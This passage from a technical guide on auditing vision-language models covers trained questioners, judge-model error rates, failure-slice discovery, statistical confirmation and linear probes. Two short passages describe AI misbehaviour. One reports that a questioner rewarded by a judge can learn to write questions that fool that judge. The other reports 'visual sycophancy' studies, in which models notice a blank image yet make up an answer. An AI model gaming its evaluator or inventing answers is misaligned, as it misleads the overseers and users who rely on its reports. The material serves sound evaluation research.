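| Retrained five times on its own successful questions | 88.4% | 38.4% | 0.19 | 103 |
| ConMe (follow-up questions based on the target's first answers) | 76.6% | 39.9% | 0.30 | 107 |
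| Reinforcement learning | 83.4% | 47.6% | 0.53 | 126 |
| Benchmark questions, then reinforcement learning | 86.7% | 50.7% | 0.57 | 109 |

Reinforcement learning found more failures than the other methods and used more varied questions. The totals of 126 and 109 are counts of skills, although the paper's conclusion describes the difference as 16% more failures. They include only skills with more than 20 questions, so a method can seem to have missed a skill that it tested with 20 or fewer. The questioner was looking for questions the target would get wrong, so the 47.6% failure rate doesn't show how often the target misreads what people ordinarily ask it.

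The diversity terms lowered the failure rate by design. Without them, the target got 66.7% of valid questions wrong, but the questioner kept reusing a few templates, such as "How many". An auditor who looked only at the failure rate would have chosen this version, even though it mostly finds the same weaknesses repeatedly.

A more capable questioner was especially useful against a more capable target. Qwen3-VL-8B got 29.4% of valid questions wrong when the questioner had 3 billion parameters and 39.0% when it had 7 billion. Some weaknesses shrank less than others as targets improved. With the smaller questioner, the failure rate for recognising signs fell only from 57.5% for the 3B target to 49.9% for the 8B target, while the rate for detecting fine differences fell from 58.2% to 12.2%. The study didn't test the leading commercial models, so it is unclear how many failures the method would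 find in them.

The questions became longer and more indirect during training. One refers to the traffic light immediately to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. If the target model answers incorrectly, it may have misread the photograph, lost track of the description, or misinterpreted what "south-west" means in a picture. An auditor should ask about the same detail in simpler words before treating the answer as a perception error.

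### How many of the failures are real

This method relies on a judge to identify every failure. Jain and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Flash's judgments with five human judgments per example. Its judgments matched the human ones on 80% of 2,000 decisions about whether a question was valid and 75% of 1,200 decisions about whether the target had failed.

Suppose a target answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A judge that errs 25% of the time in either direction flags 75 of the wrong answers, but also flags 225 of the 900 right ones. Only 75 of the 300 flagged failures, or a quarter, are real. In general, if *p* is the share of answers that are truly wrong and *e* is the judge's error rate:

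share of flagged failures that are real = p(1 − e) / [p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e]

| Answers truly wrong | Real failures if the judge errs 5% of the time | Real failures if the judge errs 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 3% |
| 10% | 68% | 25% |
| 50% | 95% | 75% |

A larger share of apparent failures are the judge's mistakes when the target is better. If the judge in this study had marked 25% of correct answers as failures and 25% of failures as correct, the reported failure rate of 47.6% would correspond to a true rate of about 45%, and 71% of the flagged failures would be real. For the 8B target with the smaller questioner, the true rate would be about 9%, and 22% of the flagged failures would be real.

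The judge's errors can't have followed exactly that pattern, because a judge that rejected a quarter of all correct answers would flag at least 25% of answers for any target, and the study reports a rate of 23.7% for one of the other methods. Where the judge disagreed with people, the people may also have been wrong. The calculation still shows why an auditor needs the two error rates separately, since rejecting right answers fills the report with false failures and accepting wrong answers hides real ones.

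Random errors by the judge would not explain why reinforcement learning produced a higher failure rate, because they make the differences between methods look smaller. If the judge were wrong 25% of the time, the true failure rates would be 14% for the untrained questioner and 45% for the trained one, a wider gap than between the reported 32.2% and 47.6%. The ranking is less certain if the judge makes more mistakes on long, indirect questions, which the trained questioner writes more often. Jain and colleagues say their human study confirms that the gains are real.

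Training can also make a judge's errors worse. The questioner is rewarded whenever the judge marks a right answer wrong, so it can learn to write questions that confuse the judge. The researchers trained with one judge, Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking, and evaluated with another, which should expose some of these questions. A second judge doesn't help with mistakes that both judges make. If the judge and the target make the same mistake counting items on a crowded shelf, the judge accepts the wrong answer and the questioner gets no reward, so training would steer it away from a real failure.

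### Testing the judge with planted errors

Large, recent judges have this weakness too. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B as judges. They took good answers about images and planted errors in them, such as changing a red car to a blue one or adding a statue to a park. People checked that each error should lower the score. The table gives the share of planted errors that each judging method missed, with the range across the four models.

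| How the judge works | Errors missed |
|---|---|
| Scores one answer, with a simple prompt | 32–44% |
| Scores one answer on several named criteria | 25–33% |
| Compares one answer with a reference answer | 15–22% |
| Chooses between the good and the altered answer, on named criteria | 12–16% |

When judges scored a single answer, Khan and colleagues counted a miss if the altered answer got the same score as the original. Any change in score therefore counted as detection, which makes this method look better than it is. They also made harmless changes, such as rewording a sentence, that should not have changed the score. With the simple prompt, Gemini's score stayed the same for 32% of the planted errors and 43% of the harmless changes. For Claude, the figures were 42% and 43%, so a change in its score was almost no evidence that an answer had become worse.

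Judges caught the most errors when they chose between two answers, but they rarely called two equally good answers a tie, so they would report differences that don't matter. An auditor also usually has only one answer to assess. Giving judges a reference answer is the most practical improvement, although they can rely on its wording. When the researchers replaced the reference with a paraphrase, the share of errors that Gemini missed rose from 15% to 19%. Longer reasoning didn't consistently help, and judges sometimes described an error in their explanation without lowering the score.

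Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) identify one reason for such mistakes in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*. Judges often relied little on the image and chose the more informative answer, even when they could detect that it contradicted the image. The researchers reduced this bias by up to 17% and improved performance by up to 9.8% by having the judge first correct the candidate answers against the image, then compare them with the corrected version. The bias is particularly harmful in an audit of perception because a confident description full of invented detail may pass while a short, accurate answer fails.

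Requiring several judges to agree also means missing more real failures. In the earlier example, with 100 wrong answers out of 1,000, requiring agreement among three judges would raise the share of flagged answers that are real failures from 25% to 75%, but would catch only 42 of the 100. This assumes the judges make mistakes independently. VLMs that share an encoder or training data probably don't, so the benefit would be smaller.

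Checking the judge's verdicts by hand is more reliable. An auditor can take a random sample of 100 answers the judge flagged and ask people who can see the images whether each is wrong. If they confirm 40, about 40% of all flagged answers are real failures, give or take 10 points. A second sample, from the answers the judge passed, shows how often it missed a failure. The auditor should repeat both checks within any subgroup that looks weak, because a judge that is accurate overall may still be inaccurate on that subgroup.

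### Questions collected from people

One way to find unexpected failures is to ask people to look for them. For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked students in a graduate AI course to each propose five questions that seemed easy for humans but that leading chatbots got wrong in October 2025. The researchers cut the 287 questions to 235 by removing duplicates and questions that were too hard for people or too easy for models. For each remaining question, they wrote a reference solution that listed the conditions for a correct answer and common mistakes.

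Only 43 of the questions combine an image with a written answer. The rest are text-only or ask for a picture. On those 43, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.7%, with standard errors of more than 6 points, so the gap may be due to chance. On 21 questions about counting visible objects, no model exceeded 60%. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 scored 36.0% and 37.8% on the 43 questions, so newer models have improved a lot. Part of the increase may have arisen because students chose the questions to defeat the models of late 2025.

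The grading was much more reliable than in the reinforcement-learning study, even though both used Gemini 3 Flash. Here the grader had the reference solutions and could run code. It agreed with people on 96.6% of 88 written answers, wrongly rejecting 1 of 47 correct answers and wrongly accepting 2 of 41 incorrect ones. With those error rates and a target that gets 10% of answers wrong, about 83% of flagged failures would be real. But one wrongful rejection in 47 gives only a rough estimate of that error rate. The sample can't rule out a true rate of 11%, at which about half of flagged failures would be real. The two studies also used different questions and people, so the reference solutions may explain only part of the improvement.

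People tend to overlook small or tedious details, and Jain and colleagues argue that people favour prominent objects. Students may also test for failures they have already heard about, such as miscounting. Santelmo and colleagues acknowledge that the questions reflect the weaknesses of the two models the students mainly tried to defeat, and that they did not measure human scores. But people can think of inputs that a collection of everyday photographs lacks. For example, students asked which words are marked in a word-search puzzle and what the shortest route is through a diagram of arrows.

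A trained questioner can examine thousands of details, but only in the images it receives. If it were run only on COCO, it would not generate questions about warehouse labels or hospital scans. It also tends to miss failures that its judge shares.

Finding CLIP-blind pairs doesn't require a judge, but a person must write the questions. The method misses differences that neither CLIP nor DINOv2 represents, much as slice discovery fails when the embedding is poor. It also misses cases in which the encoder captures a detail but the language model doesn't use it, which Veikherman and colleagues found to be common in two small models.

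For the warehouse, an auditor could ask staff for photographs that have caused trouble, then run a questioner on a larger sample of the company's own images. People would write reference answers for the questions that seem to expose a weakness, and the auditor would retest each suspected failure on new photographs.

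## Confirming that a suspected failure is real

Retesting matters because a search for failures reports some subgroups on which the model does no worse than elsewhere and misses others on which it really fails. Researchers have measured both kinds of mistake, though mostly on image classifiers and object detectors.

### How often discovery methods succeed

The usual way to count missed failures is to plant a weakness and see whether a method finds it. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 such tests from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings. In each, a model did worse on a known subgroup because that subgroup was rare in training, had many wrong labels, or lacked a clue that usually accompanied the right answer. Their method, Domino, found the subgroup in 36% of the tests, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The abstract also reports that Domino named the subgroup exactly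 in 35% of cases, but that figure counts synonyms and covers only rare subgroups in photographs. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give people a false sense of security.

Plumb and colleagues studied what makes a weakness hard to find. In their test, SpotCheck, a model has to say whether a computer-generated image of simple shapes contains a square. To create a blind spot, the researchers mislabelled every training image that fitted a description, such as those with both a square and a circle. The trained models were almost never right on images in a blind spot, but were right about 99% of the time on other images. The researchers used four methods to search for the blind spots in 100 of these models, each of which had one to three. They used photographs in a second experiment, where the blind spots included photographs of zebras, or of elephants with people.

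| Method | Blind spots found, simple shapes | False groups, simple shapes | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot (the researchers' own) | 88% | 2% | 48% |

All four methods did much worse on photographs, even with a looser definition of success. The share of false groups looks low partly because it leaves out models on which a method found no blind spots. The researchers couldn't calculate this share for photographs, because a "false" group might be a real weakness that they hadn't planted.

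When a model had more blind spots, the methods found a smaller share of them, often because they merged several into one group. Narrow blind spots, which combine more features and so contain fewer images, were harder to find for every method except Spotlight. All four methods also did worse when a blind spot depended on the square's position in the image. A VLM probably has many weaknesses, some of them narrow, so an audit's results are likely to be closer to the last column than to the first.

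### Whether people draw the right conclusion

A group of errors becomes useful once somebody describes it correctly. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) recruited 15 computer science students with experience in machine learning. The study tested a model that detected objects in photographs, using five kinds of object, including airplanes and broccoli. Domino, PlaneSpot and a baseline that picked errors at random each supplied 20 groups. Each student looked at 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them, and wrote down the kind of image on which the model seemed to fail.

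To test a hypothesis, the researchers collected up to 40 images that fitted the description. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on images of that object in general. They couldn't find enough matching images for 44 of the 180 hypotheses, which left 136. Of the remaining hypotheses based on random errors, 35% were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only Domino's lead over the random-error baseline was statistically significant, and more than a quarter of the hypotheses based on its groups were still wrong.

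Students' hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when most of the images in a group fitted their description. When at least 15 of the 20 images shown did, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for the two algorithms overall. Three students saw each group, and all three described it the same way for only 25% of the algorithms' groups.

Domino's automatic descriptions did worse in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022), which tested them on a stronger classifier. The descriptions were nonsensical or left out the object 62% of the time for one version of Domino and 33% of the time for another. The researchers tested each remaining description on 50 new images, and the classifier failed on 8.6% of the images for the first version and 7.3% for the second. For example, "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" is a clear description, but the classifier failed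 on only 10% of the images that matched it.

These rates are below the classifier's 11.5% failure rate on the original test set, but on that set an answer also counted as wrong if it named a different object in the picture. A fairer comparison is with plain descriptions such as "a photo of a banana", on which the classifier failed 1.3% of the time. Domino had therefore found somewhat harder images. The failure rate was 28.5% for descriptions that people refined by repeatedly trying new images.

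### A blind test that selected an easy subgroup

In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, Mansouri (2026) ran a blinded search that ended up far from the classifier's worst failures. The images showed land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. Mansouri searched for images where little of the classifier's evidence about the bird remained after subtracting what the background could explain, not for images the classifier got wrong. Mansouri kept the background labels sealed and fixed the selection rule before applying it to new images.

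The classifier was right on 98.8% of the selected group, compared with 76.3% overall and 57.3% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Mansouri unsealed the labels and found that 97% of the selected group were land birds on land backgrounds, an easy combination.

The search found a group that scored well on its formula, but the formula also favours images on which the classifier is very confident, and nearly all the confident answers in this group were correct. A control search that used a random direction in place of the background scored about as well, so the theory about backgrounds added nothing detectable. Mansouri claims only that the group has little information by this measure, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether it is unusually sensitive to a change of background. Blinding stops an auditor from adjusting a result to fit expectations, but the auditor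 still has to test the error rate directly.

### The confirmation procedure

Suppose the warehouse's VLM seems to misread lot numbers on labels under plastic film.

1. **Write the subgroup down as a rule.** For example, "plastic film covers the whole lot number".
2. **Collect fresh examples by that rule.** Choose them before seeing the model's answers.
3. **Check the labels.** People read each lot number without seeing what the model wrote.
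4. **Compare with matched examples that lack the property.** Photograph the same packages without the film.
5. **Repeat with reworded questions.** Check that each new wording has the same right answer.

A good rule lets two people who have never seen the errors sort the same photographs in the same way. "Shiny packaging" would probably not meet this standard. If the auditor changes the rule after seeing the results, the next test needs new photographs.

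The fresh examples should represent everything that fits the rule, not just the kind of errors that suggested it. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that takes a written criterion and looks for all the examples that meet it. A random sample of the matching examples also works. Taking the images that best match a text description, as Johnson and colleagues did, is quicker but favours typical cases.

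Label checks matter most when an algorithm chose the group because the model made many errors on it, since wrong reference answers can make correct model answers look like errors. Some lot numbers may also be impossible for even a person to read through the film, so the auditor should report those photographs separately.

Photographing the same package twice keeps the label, camera and lighting the same. If the auditor has to edit images instead, the matched images need similar editing, because editing can itself cause errors. Mansouri did this in a separate experiment with water birds on water, which the classifier got right 92.0% of the time. Pasting the birds onto a different water background left accuracy at 93.2%, while pasting them onto land lowered it to 40.6%. Cutting and pasting therefore did little harm, and the 52.6-point drop came from the type of background. A classifier with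 high accuracy on a subgroup can still fail on it when conditions change.

Rewording needs a similar check. In *VLTest*, Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) altered images and questions for eight VLMs. A judge model first decided whether the original answer was still correct, without seeing the tested model's response. It then decided whether that response was wrong. The judge confirmed 81.7% of the apparent failures. The rest included cases where the alteration had changed the correct answer. People agreed with the judge on 88.8% to 94.6% of the failures it confirmed.

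Some failures appeared only when both the image and the question changed. Duan and colleagues attributed a failure to the combination only if the model handled each change correctly on its own, and their checks rejected 22.5% of these candidates. In the warehouse, the same design needs four runs, with the original and the reworded question each tested on photographs with and without film. If the model misreads the film photographs under only one wording, the auditor should name that wording in the finding. Three wordings give 150 answers about 50 packages, but the auditor should still base the margin of error on 50, because answers about the same package tend to be right or wrong together.

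### Margins of error

Suppose the model reads 30 of 50 lot numbers under film correctly. Its accuracy in the sample is 60%, but its accuracy on all such photographs could be quite different. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range:

interval = [ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the accuracy in the sample, *n* is the number of examples, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 50, the interval is (0.638 ± 0.141) / 1.077, or about 46% to 72%.

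A simpler formula based on the normal distribution is unreliable in small samples. If a model gets all 20 questions right, that formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the normal formula with fewer than a few hundred questions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several methods on small samples and recommends the Wilson interval for answers scored right or wrong.

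The comparison with the matched photographs needs its own interval. Here are the results for the 50 packages:

| | Right without film | Wrong without film |
|---|---|---|
| Right with film | 28 | 2 |
| Wrong with film | 17 | 3 |

The model was right on 45 of 50 packages without film and 30 of 50 with it, a gap of 30 percentage points. Treating the two sets as separate samples gives a 95% interval of about 13 to 45 points. Comparing each package with and without film gives stronger evidence. The film changed the outcome for 19 packages, and in 17 of them the model was right only without it. If film made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 tests.

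A gap can be real but too small to matter. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) recommends setting the largest acceptable gap in advance and certifying a violation only if the lower end of the interval exceeds that limit. With a limit of 10 points, the film result counts as a violation. An interval from 3 to 35 points would show that the gap is real, but not that it exceeds the limit.

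Tang and colleagues treat early warning as a separate task, in which missing a problem is worse than a false alarm, and offer more sensitive tests for it. With their settings and a large sample, the most sensitive test raises an alarm 12.6% of the time when the gap is exactly at the limit, compared with 5% for the certification test. By their formula, the most sensitive test performs like an ordinary one-sided test at the 8% level that also raises an alarm at random 5% of the time. An auditor can probably do as well by loosening the threshold of an ordinary test, though a warning from either test still needs confirmation.

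### False alarms from a large search

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% on every kind of input. A random slice of 20 items will show an accuracy of 70% or less about 1.1% of the time, so a search that flags slices at that threshold will produce about 11 false alarms per 1,000 slices. If another five slices had a true accuracy of 60%, the search would catch about four of them, and only 28% of the flagged slices would have a real problem. Algorithms that deliberately group errors together can produce even more false alarms. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) warns that when slices are small, many apparent problems are due to chance.

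Held-out confirmation means testing the suspected slices on data not used in the search. If the auditor tests each of the 11 false alarms on 50 fresh items, each has only a 2.5% chance of showing ten or more errors, so on average about 0.3 of the 11 would reach that threshold. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, suggest splitting the data when the number of possible subgroups is unlimited, using one part to choose the groups and the other to test them. If the second part has too few examples of a rare subgroup, the auditor has to collect more.

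Testing many suspected slices on fresh data can still produce false alarms, so the threshold has to account for the number of tests. Suppose the auditor tests 12 slices on 50 fresh items each. The p-value is the chance of seeing at least that many errors if the true accuracy were 90%. These are the five slices with the most errors:

| Errors out of 50 | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
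|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | below 0.0001 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| 13 | 0.0010 | 0.0042 | 0.0083 |
| 11 | 0.0094 | 0.0042 | 0.0125 |
| 10 | 0.0245 | 0.0042 | 0.0167 |
| 9 | 0.0579 | 0.0042 | 0.0208 |

Without a correction, the first four slices would pass the usual limit of 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, and only the first two slices pass it. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/12, the second with 0.05 × 2/12, and so on. It accepts every slice up to and including the last one within its limit, which here means the first three. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted slices at or below 5%.

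Cherian and Candès choose the correction to suit the audit's purpose. They use Benjamini–Hochberg to flag possible problems, because a few false flags do limited harm. They prove that it works in large samples for right-or-wrong scores, even when subgroups overlap, provided the accuracy used for comparison is known in advance. To certify that subgroups are acceptable, they require a high probability that every certificate is correct. They applied the flagging method to COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above average. It flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, a pattern that an audit by race alone would not show.

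Without fresh data, the auditor has to correct for all 1,000 slices in the original search. The Bonferroni limit would be 0.00005, and a slice of 20 would need at least ten errors to meet it. A slice with a true accuracy of 60% would have that many errors only about 24% of the time.

### What a null result means

A null result puts an upper limit on the plausible error rate of a tested subgroup. Suppose the model had read 45 of the 50 lot numbers under film correctly, the same rate as without film. The Wilson interval for its error rate would be 4% to 21%, so the auditor could conclude that an error rate above 21% is unlikely, but not that film makes no difference. If the true error rate were 20%, double the usual rate, a sample of 50 would show ten or more errors only 56% of the time. With 200 photographs and a similar false-alarm rate, the test would detect this increase about 98% of the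 time.

The bounds must be wider to hold for several subgroups at once. If an auditor calculates separate 95% intervals for 20 independent subgroups, there is a 64% chance that at least one misses the true value. Using 99.75% intervals reduces that chance to about 5%, but raises the upper bound on the error rate for five errors in 50 examples from 21% to just under 30%. Cherian and Candès provide a less conservative method for overlapping groups, but it still needs a lot of data. In one simulation, it certified 15% of the groups that met the standard with 100 examples in total, and 71% with 1,600.

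A null result doesn't cover subgroups that nobody tested, including narrower ones inside those that passed. For example, the model might read flat labels under film well but curved ones badly. The bound also applies only to photographs like those in the sample, so a new camera could make it invalid. An automatic search that finds nothing adds little reassurance, since the best method in the SpotCheck study found fewer than half of the planted blind spots in photographs.

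### What an audit report should contain

For each suspected failure, the report should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the test:

- the written rule, with borderline examples, and whether the auditor changed it after seeing any results
- the number of subgroups in the search and in the confirmation test, including those that came to nothing, and the correction for multiple tests
- the source of the fresh examples, how the auditor selected them, and how many they excluded and why
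- who checked the labels, how often they disagreed, and the judge model's error rate within the subgroup if a judge scored the answers
- the number of right answers and the total for the subgroup and its matched examples, with intervals for both accuracies and for the gap
- the largest acceptable gap, and when the auditor set it
- every wording of the question, with its own result
- the model version, settings and image size
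- an upper bound on the error rate of each subgroup that passed, and a list of the subgroups that the auditor suspected but could not test

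## Telling misperception from missing knowledge or poor reasoning

Once a failure is confirmed, the right fix depends on its cause. Suppose an identification app labels a houseplant safe for cats when it is poisonous. The photograph may be too blurred to show the leaves, or the model may never have learned the species. The model may also identify the plant correctly but lack the fact that it is poisonous, or have that fact and still reach the wrong conclusion. The user sees the same wrong answer in each case, but a sharper photograph won't help if the model never learned the species, and a better image encoder won't supply a missing fact about toxicity.

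### The attribution tree

Vo and colleagues separate most of these causes with a series of tests. The tests suit questions that require a model to recognise something and then recall a fact about it. The researchers first removed every question that any of their four models could answer from a blank white image, a version of the no-image test. They then applied four checks:

1. **Recognition.** Ask whether the image shows the correct subject, by name. Repeat the question with three wrong names of the same kind, such as three other mammals. The model passes only if it says yes to the right name and no to all three wrong ones.
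2. **Image quality.** If the model fails, find out whether it recognises the subject in a better image.
3. **The original question.** If the model passes the recognition check, see whether it answers the factual question correctly.
4. **The question with the name.** If it answers wrongly, ask again and name the subject, for example "What year was Tom Cruise born?" instead of "What year was this actor born?"

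| Recognises the subject? | Further result | Outcome | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Recognises it in a clear image | Visual-evidence failure | Improve the image |
| No | Doesn't recognise it in a clear image | Unknown entity | Tell the model what the image shows |
| Yes | Answers correctly | Success | None |
| Yes | Answers correctly only when given the name | Unrecallable fact | Put the name in the question |
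| Yes | Answers wrongly both times | Unknown fact | Supply the fact |

Because the recognition check includes three wrong names, a model that answers yes to everything will fail, and one that guesses at random would pass only one time in 16. But the researchers picked the wrong names at random from the same kind of subject, so a model with only a rough idea of the subject could still pass. An auditor should use the names of close look-alikes instead.

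For the second check, the researchers took clear images that the model recognised and added increasing blur, noise and compression until it failed to recognise them. An auditor usually works in the opposite direction, starting with a poor photograph and having to take a better one.

Suppose the warehouse's model receives a photograph of a drum marked with a flame above a circle, the symbol for oxidising material. Asked what to keep the drum away from, it answers "water", but the right answer is anything that burns. The auditor then asks, in four separate questions, whether the symbol stands for oxidising, flammable, corrosive or explosive material. If the model answers yes to "flammable" as well as "oxidising", it has failed the recognition check, because the symbol for flammable material is a flame without the circle. The auditor takes a close-up and repeats the four questions. If the model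 now passes, the first photograph was the problem. If it fails again, it probably lacks knowledge of the symbol.

If the model passes the recognition check on the first photograph, the auditor asks it what oxidising material should be kept away from. A correct answer means the model has learned the rule but didn't retrieve it when shown the picture, so the warehouse could have the model name the symbol before answering. If the model still answers "water", it needs to be given the storage rules.

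### What the tree found

Vo and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 4,863 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and 2,116 about plants and animals. The table gives the range across the models. It leaves out visual-evidence failures, because the researchers created those themselves.

| Outcome | Celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings | Plants and animals |
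|---|---|---|
| Unknown fact | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |
| Unrecallable fact | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |
| Unknown entity | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
| Success (best model) | 34.9% | 20.8% |

Most wrong answers came after the model had recognised the subject, so for this kind of question most were not perception errors.

The researchers also trained small classifiers to predict each result from the model's internal numbers, taken before it started writing its answer. Each classifier is scored on how well it ranks the cases it is meant to detect above the others. A perfect score is 100, and the last column shows the score for random guessing.

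| Prediction | Best internal signal | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model recognise the subject? | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Is the image degraded, or the subject unknown? | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Will a model that recognises the subject answer correctly? | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Is the fact missing, or just not recalled? | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The 97.0 applies only to artificially damaged images, and the classifier may have learned to detect the damage rather than the loss of recognition. The last score is barely better than guessing, so an auditor who needs to know whether a fact is missing should include the name in the question.

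Finally, the researchers used the predictions to choose a remedy for each question. GPT-5 repaired the image, identified the subject, added its name to the question or supplied relevant facts, and the original model then answered again. Accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 percentage points. For Qwen3-VL-8B on plants and animals, it rose from 6.3% to 45.6%. In most settings, supplying facts produced the largest share of the gain, but those facts may sometimes have included the answer. The gains are relative to no help, so they don't show how much better the matched remedies were than giving every question the same help.

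### Testing the reasoning separately

The tree has no branch for poor reasoning. If a model identifies the subject correctly and has the relevant facts but draws the wrong conclusion, the tree would classify the error as "unknown fact". An auditor can check for this by replacing the image with an accurate description.

Suppose a shelf holds 50 boxes, a pallet holds 12, and the model says that the boxes need four pallets. The right answer is five. The auditor asks two more questions:

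- **Reading only:** "How many boxes are on the shelf?"
- **Reasoning only:** "There are 50 boxes and each pallet holds 12. How many pallets are needed?" This time there is no image.

If the model counts 44 boxes but answers the second question correctly, it misread the shelf. If it counts 50 but still says four pallets, it probably rounded down when it should have rounded up. If it gets both wrong, fixing its vision won't be enough. This test works best when a few words or numbers can capture everything that matters in the image. With a complicated scene, whoever writes the description has to pick out the important details, and picking them out may be what the model found difficult.

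The same questions can also expose misreadings behind right answers. Any count from 49 to 60 leads to five pallets, so a model that counts 58 boxes gets the right answer despite being off by eight. An auditor who scores only the number of pallets will overestimate how well the model counts, and the error will matter when somebody uses the count for something else. It is therefore worth asking the reading question for a sample of correct answers too.

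### Did the encoder lose the information?

A model can misread an image because its image encoder fails to capture the right information or because its language model fails to use it. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) brought attention to the question of which is at fault with BlindTest, a set of seven tasks using simple shapes. The tasks ask, for example, whether two circles overlap, how many times two lines cross, or which letter in a word has a red oval around it. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 58.07%, compared with 24% for random guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 77.84%. The models had most trouble when shapes touched or nearly touched. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suspected that encoders, which process the image before the language model considers the question, might not capture exact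 positions.

The BlindTest researchers compared the models' vision to that of a short-sighted person at best, and at worst to an intelligent blind person making guesses. The programmer Willison (2024), in a post with the same title as their paper, *Vision language models are blind*, found the failures interesting but thought this conclusion was like calling language models useless because they can't count letters. Some of the researchers' results support his objection. The models judged the two circles correctly 86.70% of the time, and GPT-4o had done very well on ordinary eye charts in preliminary tests. All four models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

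In a follow-up, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, in *Vision language models fail to translate detailed visual features into words*, checked whether the encoder was really to blame. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's embeddings while the model itself stays unchanged:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the numbers in the embedding. Training on labelled examples sets the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b. For a yes/no question, the probe outputs yes if the score is above zero.

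The researchers trained probes for two BlindTest tasks on LLaVA-OneVision (0.5 billion parameters) and Phi-3.5-vision (4.2 billion). The probes were right at least 99.47% of the time on the encoder's output and did equally well on the connector's output, so neither component had lost the information. The models' own answers were right only 33% and 38% of the time on line crossings, where guessing would score 33%, and 73% and 84% of the time on circles. The encoder was therefore not the bottleneck for these two small models on these tasks.

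### Correct information and a wrong report

Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, found a similar gap in a larger model. Their picture shows a short sloping line on the left and a column of 11 dots on the right. If extended, the line would hit the top dot, but people tend to choose a much lower one. Only 6 of 131 people chose correctly, and the average answer was between the fourth and fifth dots. Five models, including GPT-5.5 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were correct in 2 of 299 attempts.

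In one of the five, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a linear probe on the encoder located the target to within about 0.7 dots. But the model's own answers were off by 4.2 dots when it counted from the top and 5.6 when it counted from the bottom.

To see where the error arose, the researchers used a logit lens, which applies the model's final word-prediction step to earlier layers to show what the model would predict if processing stopped there. The correct answer, "1", was briefly the most probable around layers 35 to 45 of 64, peaking at a probability of about 0.5, before "5" overtook it. The researchers conclude that later layers overwrite the correct answer.

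The evidence from the encoder is stronger than the evidence about the layers. The behavioural comparison used a single picture whose correct answer was dot 1, so the middle layers could have favoured "1" simply because they favour that number in general. The researchers recommend testing pictures where the correct dot is in the middle. The error was also hard to correct through prompting. The model's average answer barely changed when the researchers named the illusion, told the model to ignore prior knowledge, or tried 390 different introductions to the question. Only prompts that gave information about the answer helped. A hint shifted the average partway, and revealing the answer nearly eliminated the error.

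Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, looked at whether models register that an image is blank, even if they don't mention it. They asked nine open models 1,000 questions each, first with the real image and then with a black one, and applied three tests:

1. Does the black image make statements such as "The image is completely black" much more probable?
2. Does it substantially change the probabilities of the words in the model's response?
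3. Does the model refuse to answer, or answer as if it could see something?

The model failed the first test in 5.6% of the 9,000 cases and the second in 18.6%. In 47.8%, it passed both and refused to answer or pointed out that the image was blank. In the remaining 28.1%, it passed both but made up an answer, which Hong and Quan call visual sycophancy. Earlier versions of the paper put this figure at 75.9% because they counted many refusals as made-up answers. The corrected rate ranges from 0.9% for Qwen3-VL-32B to 71.8% for Pixtral-12B.

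Linear probes distinguished black images from real ones at least 99% of the time in all nine models. This shows that the models register the missing image, but not whether they encode the right answer when the image is there. Scores from the first two tests also poorly predicted whether a model would answer correctly about the real image. The study does show that reading a response may not be enough, since 20 of the 25 made-up answers on which two human readers agreed gave no sign that the image was blank.

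### What a linear probe can and cannot prove

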